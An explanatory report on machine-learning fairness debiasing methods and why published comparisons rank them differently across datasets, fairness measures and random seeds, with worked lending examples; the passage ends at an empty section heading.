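# Why fairness debiasing methods rank differently across datasets and random seeds, and how to choose one

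## Debiasing methods, fairness measures and how a comparison ranks them

A debiasing method reduces differences in how a machine-learning model treats demographic groups. Most such methods are for classification, in which a model assigns each case to one of a few classes, such as whether to grant or refuse a loan, or whether a defendant is expected to reoffend. The models learn from past records and tend to reproduce the group differences in those records. In the Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census widely used in fairness research, 31% of men and 11% of women are labelled "high income". *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains that a model trained on this dataset predicts high income more readily for men. Deleting the column for sex changes little, because other columns correlate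 with sex.

Free software libraries offer many debiasing methods. IBM's AIF360 had nine when *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduced it. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) counts 15 there and six in Fairlearn, a library that began at Microsoft. Choosing a method is hard even for specialists. When Bellamy and colleagues tested an early web demonstration that let people choose a dataset, protected attributes and a fairness measure, the choices overwhelmed users who already knew the field. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of published methods in the hundreds and describes practitioners who struggle to find one that fits their task and data. A ranking could help them choose, but none of the large comparisons has found a method that comes first everywhere.

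### Measuring the gap between groups

A protected attribute is the characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Fifty of the first group would repay a loan, and 20 of the second. These shares, 0.50 and 0.20, are the groups' base rates. A model now grants or refuses each loan, and a confusion matrix for each group counts its right and wrong predictions:

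| | Would repay, granted | Would repay, refused | Would default, granted | Would default, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Group B | 14 | 6 | 8 | 72 |

Three rates follow for each group. The selection rate *s* is the share of all applicants who get the loan: 55/100 = 0.55 in A and 22/100 = 0.22 in B. The true positive rate *t* is the share of repayers who get it: 40/50 = 0.80 and 14/20 = 0.70. The false positive rate *f* is the share of defaulters who get it: 15/50 = 0.30 and 8/80 = 0.10. The fairness measures are gaps in these rates:

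- demographic parity difference = largest *s* − smallest *s* = 0.55 − 0.22 = 0.33
- equal opportunity difference = largest *t* − smallest *t* = 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10
- equalized odds difference = the larger of the gap in *t* and the gap in *f* = max(0.10, 0.20) = 0.20

The ideal value of all three measures is zero, but they reflect different ideas of fairness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they thought demographic parity was flawed. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing applicants carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as it approved the same share of each. And a model that made no errors would fail it here, because it would grant loans to 50% of A and 20% of B.

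Equalized odds and equal selection rates conflict when groups have different base rates. A group with base rate *b*, true positive rate *t* and false positive rate *f* has a selection rate of *s* = *bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, the equalized odds difference is zero, and the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by (*t* − *f*). That gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or *t* equals *f*. If *t* equals *f*, the model is useless because it grants loans to repayers and defaulters at the same rate.

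Fairness figures from two papers are comparable only if the formulas match, and measures with the same name can have different formulas. Chen and colleagues use "EOD" for equal opportunity difference, and they also report an average odds difference, the mean of the gaps in *t* and *f* (0.15 in the example). Simson and colleagues use "EOD" for equalized odds difference, but the formula they print compares only true positive rates. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) measures how far each group's rate is from the overall rate instead of from the other group's rate, which would turn the 0.33 above into 0.165.

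### How the methods work

Bellamy and colleagues sort debiasing methods by what the user can change. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training procedure, and post-processing changes the outputs of a trained model.

Reweighing, a pre-processing method that Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012, leaves every record as it is and gives each one a weight. The aim is to remove the statistical dependence between group and label. For a person in group *a* with label *y*, the weight is the frequency that the combination would have if group and label were independent, divided by its actual frequency:

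*w*(*a*, *y*) = P(*a*) × P(*y*) / P(*a*, *y*)

In the lending example, 70 of the 200 applicants would repay. A repayer in group A gets the weight (0.5 × 0.35)/0.25 = 0.70, and a repayer in group B gets (0.5 × 0.35)/0.10 = 1.75. Defaulters get 1.30 in A and about 0.81 in B. The weighted base rate is now 35% in both groups, and an ordinary classifier trains on the weighted records. As Defrance and colleagues point out, the classifier has to accept weights, and not every kind does. Reweighing needs the protected attribute to compute the weights but not to make decisions later. It equalises the base rates in the data, but Agarwal and colleagues found that models trained this way often kept a substantial gap in their predictions.

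Learning Fair Representations, from a 2013 paper by Richard Zemel and colleagues, replaces the records altogether. It places a small number of prototypes, which are points in the space of the features, and describes each person by degrees of membership in them, higher for nearer prototypes. It then predicts the label as a weighted sum of the memberships. Training moves the prototypes so as to minimise a total of three losses,

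*A*x *L*x + *A*y *L*y + *A*z *L*z,

where *L*x is the error in reconstructing the original features from the memberships, *L*y is the prediction error, and *L*z adds up, over all prototypes, the gap between the two groups' average memberships. When *L*z reaches zero the groups have the same average score, though the shares above a cut-off can still differ. The three multipliers *A* set the balance between fairness, accuracy and fidelity to the data. Training requires the protected attribute. A later decision requires it only if the implementation uses it as a feature or measures distance differently for each group.

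Adversarial debiasing works during training. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two models together: a predictor, which estimates the label from the features, and an adversary, which estimates the protected attribute from the predictor's output. If the adversary can do no better than chance, the output carries no information about the group. For equalized odds the adversary also receives the true label, and for equal opportunity it trains only on people whose true label is the favourable one. Each training step first improves the adversary and then moves the predictor's weights against the direction

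*g* − proj(*g* onto *h*) − *αh*.

Here *g* is the gradient of the predictor's loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and *h* is the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same weights. The middle term removes from *g* any movement that would make the adversary more accurate. The last term makes the adversary less accurate, and *α* sets the strength of this effect. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method reaches the chosen fairness definition if training converges, but the proof relies on assumptions about the shape of the losses that they say most neural networks do not meet.

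The adversary is not used after training. The predictor usually takes the protected attribute as an input, although Zhang and colleagues note that it need not. In their small artificial test, plain logistic regression gave group membership a weight of +0.7, while the debiased model gave it −0.6 to cancel the information about the group in the other feature. Someone who cannot supply the attribute at decision time therefore has to train and test the version without it, because results obtained with the attribute may not carry over. According to Defrance and colleagues, the AIF360 implementation targets only demographic parity, so ranking it by equalized odds measures it against a goal it was not designed to meet.

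The reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues turns the fairness requirement into penalties on predictions, which any classifier that accepts weights can handle. For demographic parity with two groups, its grid search adds a penalty *δ* to every favourable prediction in group A. The two groups' penalties must cancel out across the whole dataset, so with groups of equal size the penalty in group B is −*δ*. At *δ* = 0.1, repayers in A get a weight of 0.9 and defaulters 1.1, while in B repayers get 1.1 and defaulters 0.9. The search trains a classifier on the weights for each of a range of values of *δ* and keeps the model with the preferred balance of accuracy and fairness. Equalized odds needs two such penalties, one for each true label. With four groups the search covers three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues say takes a prohibitive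 amount of computation. Their other algorithm, exponentiated gradient, finds the penalties by repeated adjustment and returns a random mixture of classifiers. Both algorithms need the protected attribute in training but not afterwards.

Group-specific thresholds, the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, turn a finished model's scores into decisions using cut-offs chosen separately for each group. For equal opportunity, the user picks a true positive rate and finds the single fixed cut-off that produces it in each group. Equalized odds also requires the false positive rates to match, and there may be no useful pair of cut-offs at which both rates do. The method therefore makes some decisions at random. Within a group, it refuses everyone who scores below a lower cut-off, accepts everyone who scores above an upper one, and decides the rest by a weighted coin flip. The resulting rule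 never performs better than the original model does on the group it predicts worse. The method requires no retraining, but it does require each person's group at the moment of decision, which the law or missing data may rule out.

A method's name can also be misleading. Simson and colleagues describe the post-processing method in their experiments as group-specific thresholds, but one of their results tables lists calibrated equalized odds. That is a different AIF360 method, which replaces some people's scores with their group's base rate.

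### From trained models to a ranking

A comparison starts from scenarios, each pairing a dataset with one or more protected attributes. Simson and colleagues built 136 scenarios from 44 datasets. If a dataset had fewer than four protected attributes, they used each one alone and every pair; if it had more, they used only single attributes. They reduced each attribute to two groups so that every method could run.

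Researchers repeat the experiment within each scenario because chance affects the results through both the split and the seed. A split divides the data into a part for training, a part for the final test and often a validation part for choosing settings. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as a network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Bellamy and colleagues used 25 random splits, with half the data for training, and set each model's cut-off on the validation part. Chen and colleagues drew 50 splits for each of eight scenarios and compared 17 methods, counting some procedures once for each of their settings. Simson and colleagues ran seven methods and a baseline on five seeds, each with its own split, which comes to 136 × 8 × 5 = 5,440 models. Because seed and split changed together in that design, we cannot tell how much each contributed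 to the spread among the five runs.

Many methods also have a control parameter that sets how strongly they favour fairness over accuracy, such as *α* in adversarial debiasing and *δ* in grid search. Reweighing has none. A method with a control parameter can produce a different model at each setting, so its rank depends on which model the researcher includes in the comparison. Agarwal and colleagues avoided choosing a single model by running exponentiated gradient at allowed gaps from 0.001 to 0.1 and plotting the resulting curve.

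To put different scenarios on a common footing, researchers subtract the score of an unmitigated baseline, ideally the same kind of model without any debiasing:

difference from baseline = score with the method − score of the baseline

A negative difference from baseline in a fairness gap is an improvement, though the difference may not come from debiasing alone. Simson and colleagues used logistic regression throughout, but the adversarial debiasing in AIF360 trains a small neural network, so its difference from baseline combines the effects of debiasing and of changing the model.

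Ranking is the last step: within each scenario and seed, the method with the smallest gap gets rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. Ranks discard the size of the differences, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.2. They also depend on the measure. Take the lender's model from above as the baseline, and let three invented methods, P, Q and R, make new predictions for the same 200 applicants:

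| | Group A: *s*, *t*, *f* | Group B: *s*, *t*, *f* | Demographic parity difference (change from baseline) | Equalized odds difference (change from baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.55, 0.80, 0.30 | 0.22, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| P | 0.50, 0.80, 0.20 | 0.32, 0.80, 0.20 | 0.18 (−0.15) | 0.00 (−0.20) |
| Q | 0.50, 0.80, 0.20 | 0.36, 0.90, 0.225 | 0.14 (−0.19) | 0.10 (−0.10) |
| R | 0.38, 0.70, 0.06 | 0.38, 0.90, 0.25 | 0.00 (−0.33) | 0.20 (0.00) |

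Methods P, Q and R each classify 160 of the 200 applicants correctly, against 161 for the baseline, so accuracy cannot separate them. Their order from best to worst is R, Q, P on demographic parity difference and P, Q, R on equalized odds difference. Method R appears to have had no effect on equalized odds difference, but it reversed the gap between the groups. Repayers in group A were more likely to get a loan than repayers in group B under the baseline, and are less likely to under R.

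## What published comparisons show: no method wins everywhere

Real debiasing methods change rank when the fairness measure changes, as methods P, Q and R did in the lending example, and they also change rank from one dataset to the next. The broadest evidence comes from FairGround, the corpus of 44 tabular datasets on which Simson and colleagues trained their 5,440 models.

### FairGround: seven methods on 44 datasets

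Simson and colleagues built FairGround because most fairness research relies on a handful of datasets, above all Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. COMPAS contains the criminal histories of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and is used to predict who will reoffend within two years. German Credit describes 1,000 borrowers and is used to predict who is a good credit risk. FairGround adds data on schooling, policing, medicine and mortgages, and its datasets range from 118 records to more than 3.2 million. Its 44 datasets are less varied than they may appear, because four are versions of one Portuguese bank's marketing records, three are versions of COMPAS, and nearly 60% of the data comes from the United States.

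The seven methods are Learning Fair Representations, adversarial debiasing, grid search, group-specific thresholds and three that this report has not yet described. The Disparate Impact Remover edits feature values so that a person's group is harder to infer from them, while keeping the order of people within each group. The Meta-Algorithm trains a classifier for whichever fairness measure the user specifies. GerryFair is designed to reduce unfairness across many overlapping subgroups as well as the main groups.

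A large share of these methods' differences from baseline were 0.01 or less in either direction, and Simson and colleagues regard the method as ineffective in those cases. Ranks don't show how small these differences are. Among the larger changes, a smaller fairness gap often came with worse predictions.

Learning Fair Representations, grid search and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well on fairness, but their ranks varied considerably between scenarios, and no method ranked first in all of them. A method could also rank well on fairness despite other drawbacks. Learning Fair Representations sometimes produced no usable model, and adversarial debiasing often improved fairness while greatly reducing predictive performance.

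Simson and colleagues also checked whether each method ever ranks first on equalized odds difference and on demographic parity difference, and how that depends on the datasets chosen. The middle column below uses five datasets from ABCFair, an earlier benchmark by MaryBeth Defrance and colleagues.

| Method | Adult, COMPAS and German Credit | Five ABCFair datasets | All 44 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
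| Learning Fair Representations | first on both | never first | first on both |
| Grid search | first on both | first on both | first on both |
| Adversarial debiasing | first on both | first on both | first on both |
| Meta-Algorithm | first on both | first on both | first on both |
| Disparate Impact Remover | never first | first on both | equalized odds only |
| GerryFair | never first | first on both | first on both |
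| Calibrated equalized odds | never first | first on both | first on both |

A researcher who tested only on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit would have found that three of the seven methods never ranked first, and might have dropped them. The same researcher would have dropped Learning Fair Representations if they had used the ABCFair datasets instead, although that method tends to rank well on the whole corpus.

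There are several reasons to be cautious about this table. "Equalized odds" may cover only true positive rates, and the last row may be group-specific thresholds. The Disparate Impact Remover comes first on demographic parity difference in part of the corpus but never in the full corpus, so either the columns use different protected attributes for the same datasets or the table contains an error. Coming first once is also easy to achieve, and 44 datasets give every method far more chances than three do. Four methods do so on only three datasets, so the count must include ties or single runs.

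Simson and colleagues also compared scenarios by their full results instead of by which method won. For each pair of scenarios, they took every method's differences from baseline on two performance measures and two fairness measures, and computed the rank correlation between the two sets of differences. It is +1 if the order is the same in both scenarios, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They then built a collection of scenarios, with at most one from each dataset, by repeatedly adding the scenario with the lowest average correlation with those already chosen. The collection grew to 22 scenarios before that average reached zero. So for half of the datasets in the corpus, there is a scenario whose results are, on average, no guide to the results in the scenarios chosen before it. However, the scenarios were chosen for their disagreement, and each correlation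 uses at most 28 pairs of numbers, so chance must account for some of the low values. Simson and colleagues call their experiments "illustrative rather than prescriptive".

### One study with three best methods

Chen and colleagues used fewer datasets and many more repetitions. They drew eight scenarios from five datasets and trained seven kinds of model in each (logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four neural networks), which makes 56 pairings of scenario and model. They ran nearly every method 50 times on every pairing and compared the results with 50 models trained without debiasing. They counted a difference as significant if a Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of values without assuming they follow a bell curve, gave a *p*-value below 0.05.

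By this count, the methods improved fairness in 46% of cases, averaged over four fairness measures, and reduced accuracy in 66%. Only seven of the 17 methods improved fairness in more than half of the cases. Which method was best depends on how we define success.

Learning Fair Representations improved fairness most often, with a significant improvement in 71% of cases. It also damaged predictive performance more often than any other method, and the damage was large in 89% of cases.

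Reweighing is the best method if success means a reasonable exchange of performance for fairness. Chen and colleagues judged the exchange with Fairea, which Max Hort and colleagues published in 2021. Fairea takes an unmitigated model's predictions and replaces a random 10% of them with the more common label, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. As more predictions are replaced, those for the two groups become more alike and the model becomes less useful. A debiasing method has a "good" trade-off if it narrows the gap between the groups and does better than this replacement procedure. It has a "win-win" if both fairness and performance improve on the original model. Chen and colleagues counted each run, judged on one pair of measures, as a case. Reweighing achieved a good trade-off or a win-win in 77% of its cases, including win-wins in 27%. Across all 17 methods, 25% of cases were "lose-lose",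 with both fairness and performance worse than before.

Fairway most often had the best trade-off, coming first or tying for first in 30% of comparisons. It removes ambiguous records from the training data and then tunes the model for performance and fairness together. The Disparate Impact Remover came first or tied in 27% of comparisons, Reweighing in 13%, and Learning Fair Representations in 10%.

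Someone who has to pick one method without testing it would want reweighing, because it seldom does harm. Fairway is more worth trying for someone who can test several methods on their own data, since a poor result would lose them only the time spent on the test.

The results behind these overall figures varied widely between scenarios. Optimized pre-processing, which makes small random changes to features and labels, had the best trade-off in 77% of comparisons on COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute, but was never best on Adult or German Credit. One version of calibrated equalized odds was best in 57% of comparisons on the Portuguese bank's data, compared with 7% overall. Rankings also changed within a dataset when only the protected attribute changed. On Adult, the Disparate Impact Remover was best in 46% of comparisons for race and 11% for sex.

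### How the order depends on the fairness measure

Chen and colleagues also ranked the 17 methods separately on each fairness measure and averaged the ranks over the 56 pairings. A lower rank is better. Error rate difference, the last column below, is the gap between groups in the share of wrong predictions.

| Method | Demographic parity difference | Average odds difference | Equal opportunity difference | Error rate difference |
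|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Fair Representations | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Reweighing | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Fairway | 10 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 10 | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| Calibrated equalized odds, weighted version | 14 | 15 | 14 | 5 |

Learning Fair Representations has the best average rank on the first three measures and the worst on the fourth. The lending example shows how this can happen. The original model is wrong about 25% of group A and 14% of group B, an error rate difference of 0.11. If the lender instead refuses everyone, the selection, true positive and false positive rates are zero in both groups, so the first three measures are perfect. But the lender is now wrong about every repayer, and repayers make up 50% of A and 20% of B, so the error rate difference rises to 0.30. A method that pushes a model towards giving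 everyone the same answer will score very well on the first three measures and poorly on the fourth. The heavy performance losses of Learning Fair Representations fit this explanation, although Chen and colleagues did not test it directly. Overwriting predictions in the Fairea analysis made the error rate difference worse for the same reason, so they had to leave that measure out.

Some measures are close substitutes. Changes in average odds difference and equal opportunity difference had a correlation of 0.91, and the relationship was significantly positive in all 56 pairings. Changes in demographic parity difference and equal opportunity difference were less consistently related, with an overall correlation of 0.69 and a significantly positive relationship in only 34 pairings. Error rate difference had a weak negative correlation with each of the other three.

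A method's results also depend on which fairness measure the user sets it to improve. Reject option classification, a post-processing method, tends to give the favourable outcome to the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one to the other group in cases near the decision boundary. When Chen and colleagues set it to reduce demographic parity difference, only 1.3% of runs worsened both that measure and accuracy, but 22.6% worsened both average odds difference and accuracy. When they set it to reduce average odds difference, the figures were 32.0% for demographic parity difference and 17.3% for average odds difference.

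### Earlier comparisons

Researchers had noticed the instability before these two studies. Simson and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Sorelle Friedler and colleagues among the work showing that seemingly minor choices in data processing and design can substantially change fairness results. They also credit *Debiasing classifiers: is reality at variance with expectation?* (2021), by Ashrya Agrawal and colleagues, with finding that performance differed considerably between datasets.

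At the credit-data company Experian, Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*. They compared 28 combinations of model and debiasing method, including some with no debiasing, on three real and four artificial datasets. In the artificial datasets, they varied whether the protected attribute affected the label directly or only through features that stood in for it. They found that such characteristics of the data affected how well the debiasing methods worked.

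Jones and colleagues also tried to reduce the comparison to one number, so that a practitioner could rank methods before settling on a cut-off or a control parameter. They averaged a performance measure over all cut-offs and all settings of the control parameter to get *K*p, did the same for a fairness measure to get *K*f, and combined the two:

fair efficiency = 2 *K*p *K*f / (*K*p + *K*f)

Fair efficiency is the harmonic mean of its two parts, so it is low if either part is low. A single figure makes it easy to pick a top method, but the averages include cut-offs and settings that nobody would use. The method with the highest fair efficiency may therefore not be the best at the setting a lender adopts.

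### Health data

*FAIR-CARE* (Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi, 2026) sets up a comparison on health data alone, which removes one possible reason for rankings to change, the differences between subjects such as loans, crime and schooling. It combines 12 debiasing methods with six models and seven datasets on conditions such as diabetes, stroke and sepsis. Pairing each dataset with its protected attributes gives 11 scenarios. With 11 fairness measures, each computed in two ways, and four performance measures, the design has 69,696 configurations. Even within this one field, the study was designed to produce separate rankings instead of a single overall one, according to how balanced the data is, which fairness and performance measures the user cares about, and which model the user trains.

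Criscuolo and colleagues compute each fairness measure in two ways, which can give opposite results. One subtracts one group's rate from the other's. The other takes the ratio of the rates, *v*, and rescales it as (*v* − 1)/(*v* + 1) so that equality is zero. They call a model fair if the result is within 0.15 of zero on either scale. Suppose a model flags 2% of one group and 5% of the other for treatment. The difference is −0.03, which passes. The ratio is 0.4, which rescales to −0.43 and fails. Such low rates are realistic in medicine, since only about 5% of the people in their stroke dataset had a stroke.

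Health datasets are often small, too. The sepsis data covers 878 patients, about 35 of whom (4%) died. Criscuolo and colleagues divide a dataset of that size into five parts and test on each in turn, which leaves about seven deaths per test, about three of them likely to be women. If the model changes its prediction for one of these women, the true positive rate for women changes by about 33 percentage points, which could easily reorder the methods.

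### Images

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) ran the equivalent test on image classifiers in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. They trained 13 methods and an unmitigated baseline on seven datasets, five times each, and tuned hyperparameters separately for every method and dataset. The tasks include recognising wavy hair in photographs of men and women, and spotting malignant skin lesions in younger and older patients. No method dominated, and the baseline was often competitive with the specialised methods.

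One of their measures is the gap in accuracy between groups. On the two medical datasets, they instead use the gap in AUC, a measure of how well a model's scores separate the two classes. Five methods each have the smallest gap on at least one of the seven datasets. GapReg, which adds a penalty for group differences to the training loss, has the smallest gap on three of them. But on Facet, where the task is to tell whether a person's face is visible, it has the largest gap of all the methods, 6.3 percentage points against 4.3 for the baseline. LAFTR, a form of adversarial training, has the smallest gap on Facet, at 2.8 points, but the largest on HAM10000, one of the skin-lesion datasets.

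Tan and colleagues do recommend one method, RandAugment, which applies random distortions to the training images and was not designed for fairness. They write that it "consistently delivers parity gains", but whether it does depends on how parity is defined. RandAugment widened the accuracy or AUC gap on five of the seven datasets, including an increase from 0.9 to 1.4 points on FairFace. It was more consistent in helping the group with the worst results, whose score rose on six datasets and stayed the same on the seventh. This makes it a good choice for improving predictions for everyone, but a doubtful one for narrowing the gap between groups.

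The pattern also holds for models that process images and text together. Tan and colleagues tested two debiasing methods, FairerCLIP and SFID, on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. SFID had the smaller accuracy or AUC gap on four datasets and FairerCLIP on three. Each method widened CLIP's original gap on three datasets.

### Language models on tabular data

Language models can also classify tabular records written out as text. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight debiasing methods for such classifiers with eight conventional methods. They used six scenarios from Adult, COMPAS and a credit-card default dataset, with three random splits. Most of the language-model methods choose which 16 labelled examples to put in the prompt. The main language model was GPT-4o-mini.

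On average, the conventional methods were fairer and more accurate, with a 48% lower demographic parity difference and 11% higher accuracy. Repeating the test on Adult with GPT-5 and three other models of that generation, all since superseded, did not change the conclusion. Training GPT-4o-mini and a smaller open model on the full training data helped considerably, but the trained models were not significantly fairer than the conventional methods in any of the 18 comparisons.

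Li and colleagues attribute the more favourable results in earlier papers partly to artificial test sets in which every combination of group and label was equally common. Such test sets give the groups equal base rates, which removes the part of the demographic parity difference caused by unequal base rates. When Li and colleagues switched from balanced to natural test data from Adult, the average demographic parity difference of the language-model methods more than doubled.

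One family of methods can therefore beat another on average, but the order within each family still changes. The results for adversarial debiasing, averaged over four kinds of model, are an example:

| Scenario | Demographic parity difference: baseline | With adversarial debiasing | Equal opportunity difference: baseline | With adversarial debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.096 | 0.218 |
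| Adult, race | 0.098 | 0.021 | 0.077 | 0.107 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.284 | 0.348 | 0.221 | 0.269 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.287 | 0.137 | 0.236 | 0.113 |
| Credit, sex | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| Credit, age | 0.053 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.007 |

Among the eight conventional methods, adversarial debiasing has the smallest demographic parity difference on Adult with race as the protected attribute. It has the largest on COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute, where the difference is larger than with no debiasing. On Adult with sex, it removes most of the demographic parity difference but more than doubles the equal opportunity difference.

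The rankings of the language-model methods vary just as much. One method uses a genetic search to choose prompt examples, all from the disadvantaged group. Of the eight language-model methods, it has the smallest demographic parity difference on the credit data with age (0.006) and the largest on COMPAS with race (0.609). Conventional methods do better on average, but not in every case. On COMPAS with sex, simply balancing the prompt examples by group and label gave a demographic parity difference of 0.015, lower than any conventional method achieved.

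### Methods that are reliably poor

Although no method wins everywhere, some do well much more often than others. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the share of runs with a good or win-win trade-off ranged from 77% for reweighing to 13% for the weighted version of calibrated equalized odds. That version made both fairness and performance worse in 68% of cases, and it significantly improved fairness in only 23%, the lowest share of the 17 methods. Choosing it would require a specific reason, possibly that it tied for the best average rank on error rate difference.

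Tan and colleagues found a similar case among the image methods. FIS, which selects the examples to train on, reduced test accuracy for both groups on six of the seven datasets, and GapReg did so on five despite its small gaps. A hospital that cannot accept worse diagnoses for any group could reasonably leave both methods off its shortlist. An organisation that must equalise selection rates might still try GapReg, which cut the demographic parity difference on HAM10000 from about 19 percentage points to 3.

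## Why the order changes from one dataset to another

Datasets differ in how often each group has the favourable label, and that alone can reorder debiasing methods. A classifier that made no errors on Adult would select 31% of men and 11% of women, which is a demographic parity difference of 0.20. To bring the difference to zero, it would have to select the same share *s* of both groups. It would then be wrong about at least |0.31 − *s*| of the men and |0.11 − *s*| of the women, and these two shares add up to at least 0.20 whatever the value of *s*. If the groups are the same size, at least 10% of all predictions are wrong, so parity costs a perfect classifier at least 10 percentage points of accuracy. For groups of any size,

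minimum error under demographic parity = smaller group's share of the data × difference in base rates.

If women make up a third of the data, the minimum is about 6.7%, which the classifier reaches by selecting 31% of both groups.

The formula sets a ceiling on accuracy, and equalizing selection rates may reduce a real model's accuracy much less than a perfect model's. The lender in the earlier example has base rates of 0.50 and 0.20, so no model with equal selection rates can classify more than 85% of applicants correctly. Method R lost only 0.5 percentage points of accuracy in reaching parity, from 80.5% to 80%, because the baseline was already below the ceiling.

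When base rates are equal, a perfect classifier already selects the same share of each group, so demographic parity doesn't force it to lose accuracy. Equalized odds never forces this loss, because a perfect classifier has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group. A method that aims at demographic parity can therefore lose a lot of accuracy on Adult and little on a dataset with equal base rates, while a method that aims at equalized odds is less affected.

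In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2024) ran seven in-processing methods on a range of tabular datasets. On Adult, COMPAS and KDD Census (another set of US income records), improving demographic parity clearly reduced accuracy. The methods struck different balances between the two, so the best one depends on how much accuracy the user will give up. Many other datasets showed no clear trade-off, and the methods' results overlapped so heavily that small differences decide the order.

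The base rates of the test data matter too. When Li and colleagues replaced balanced test sets with natural ones, the equal opportunity difference rose by 50% and the average odds difference by 36%, both less than the rise in the demographic parity difference. These two measures compare people with the same true label, so something other than the change in base rates must have raised them, possibly the small number of high-earning women in a natural sample of 512 people.

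### Which properties of a dataset predict a method's effect

Simson and colleagues used their 136 scenarios to look for dataset properties that predict a debiasing method's effects. For each method, they trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict how much the method would change the fairness and performance scores in a scenario. The inputs were properties that a program can compute from any dataset, such as the number of rows, the share of missing values, the column types, and the groups' sizes and base rates. The forests accounted for a substantial part of the variation in the results.

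How well a dataset's other columns reveal the protected attribute influenced the predicted change in equalized odds difference for every method. Simson and colleagues measured this by training a separate random forest to guess the attribute from those columns and computing its AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. This property may matter because a model that has neither the protected attribute nor any column related to it can hardly treat the groups differently, so a debiasing method has little to correct. If many columns reveal the attribute, methods that edit features, change weights or move cut-offs may give very different results.

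The difference in base rates mattered greatly for some methods and very little for others. Adversarial debiasing depended less than the other methods on how well the columns reveal the protected attribute, and more on the proportions of true/false and whole-number columns.

These importance scores measure how much a property contributes to a forest's predictions. A high score doesn't show whether a method works better or worse as the property increases, or whether the property is a cause at all. Ten of the 44 datasets come from Folktables, a collection of US census survey data, and have much in common besides their column types. The share of whole-number columns could improve the predictions only because it distinguishes those ten datasets from the rest. To find out whether column types affect adversarial debiasing, a researcher would have to encode the same records in two ways and run the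 method on both.

### Two methods and the data that suit them

Ganesh and colleagues suggest explanations for two methods. They started from a 2023 comparison by Xiaotian Han and colleagues. The Fair Fairness Benchmark, as it is called, named HSIC the method with the best overall trade-off. HSIC adds a penalty to the training loss for statistical dependence between the model's output and the protected attribute. Neural networks train on one batch of records at a time, and HSIC estimates the dependence by comparing pairs of records within the batch. A batch of 32 records has 496 pairs, while a batch of 1,024 has more than 520,000, so small batches give a much rougher estimate.

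HSIC did well on most datasets but was not clearly the best on COMPAS or German Credit, which are both small. Most of the benchmark's other datasets were large, so this weakness doesn't show in the average over all datasets. The benchmark used smaller batches for the two small datasets, which could plausibly explain the weakness, but small datasets also differ from large ones in other ways that could affect HSIC.

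LAFTR showed the opposite pattern, with poor trade-offs on most datasets but competitive ones on COMPAS. It learns a new representation of each record while an adversary tries to recover the protected attribute from it. The benchmark replaced every categorical column with one yes/no column per category, which can make a short record very long. COMPAS has the fewest categorical columns and therefore the shortest input. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that LAFTR has difficulty learning a good representation of the longer inputs. If so, its low rank elsewhere is partly due to the benchmark's encoding, and LAFTR might do better with a more compact one.

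This explanation fits the FairGround finding that column types matter for adversarial debiasing, a method related to LAFTR. But it cannot explain all of LAFTR's instability, because LAFTR's rank also varied widely in Tan and colleagues' experiments on photographs, which have no categorical columns.

### Different versions of the same problem

Two comparisons can test methods on different tasks even when they use the same data. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) identifies four ways the task varies: the stage at which a method intervenes, how the protected attributes define the groups, the fairness measure, and whether the model must produce decisions or scores.

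The definition of the groups can hide a gap completely. Suppose a model selects 40% of white men, 60% of black men, 60% of white women and 40% of black women, and the four groups are the same size. It selects 50% of each sex and 50% of each race, so the demographic parity difference is zero for both sex and race, but 0.20 between the four combined groups. A method that corrects for sex and race separately therefore has no gap to reduce, while one that handles the combined groups does. Of the ten methods in ABCFair, only two can target several attributes separately at the same time, and Learning Fair Representations accepts only two groups.

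The ranking can also change depending on whether a benchmark measures scores or decisions. Suppose two applicants in group A both score 0.6, and two in group B score 0.9 and 0.3. The average score is 0.6 in both groups, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the lender approves both applicants in A and only one in B, a demographic parity difference of 0.50. Learning Fair Representations optimises scores and exponentiated gradient optimises decisions, so a benchmark that measures only one can favour one method over the other. If a loan officer sees the score and makes the final decision, a ranking based on scores is more relevant.

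### Biased labels and biased samples

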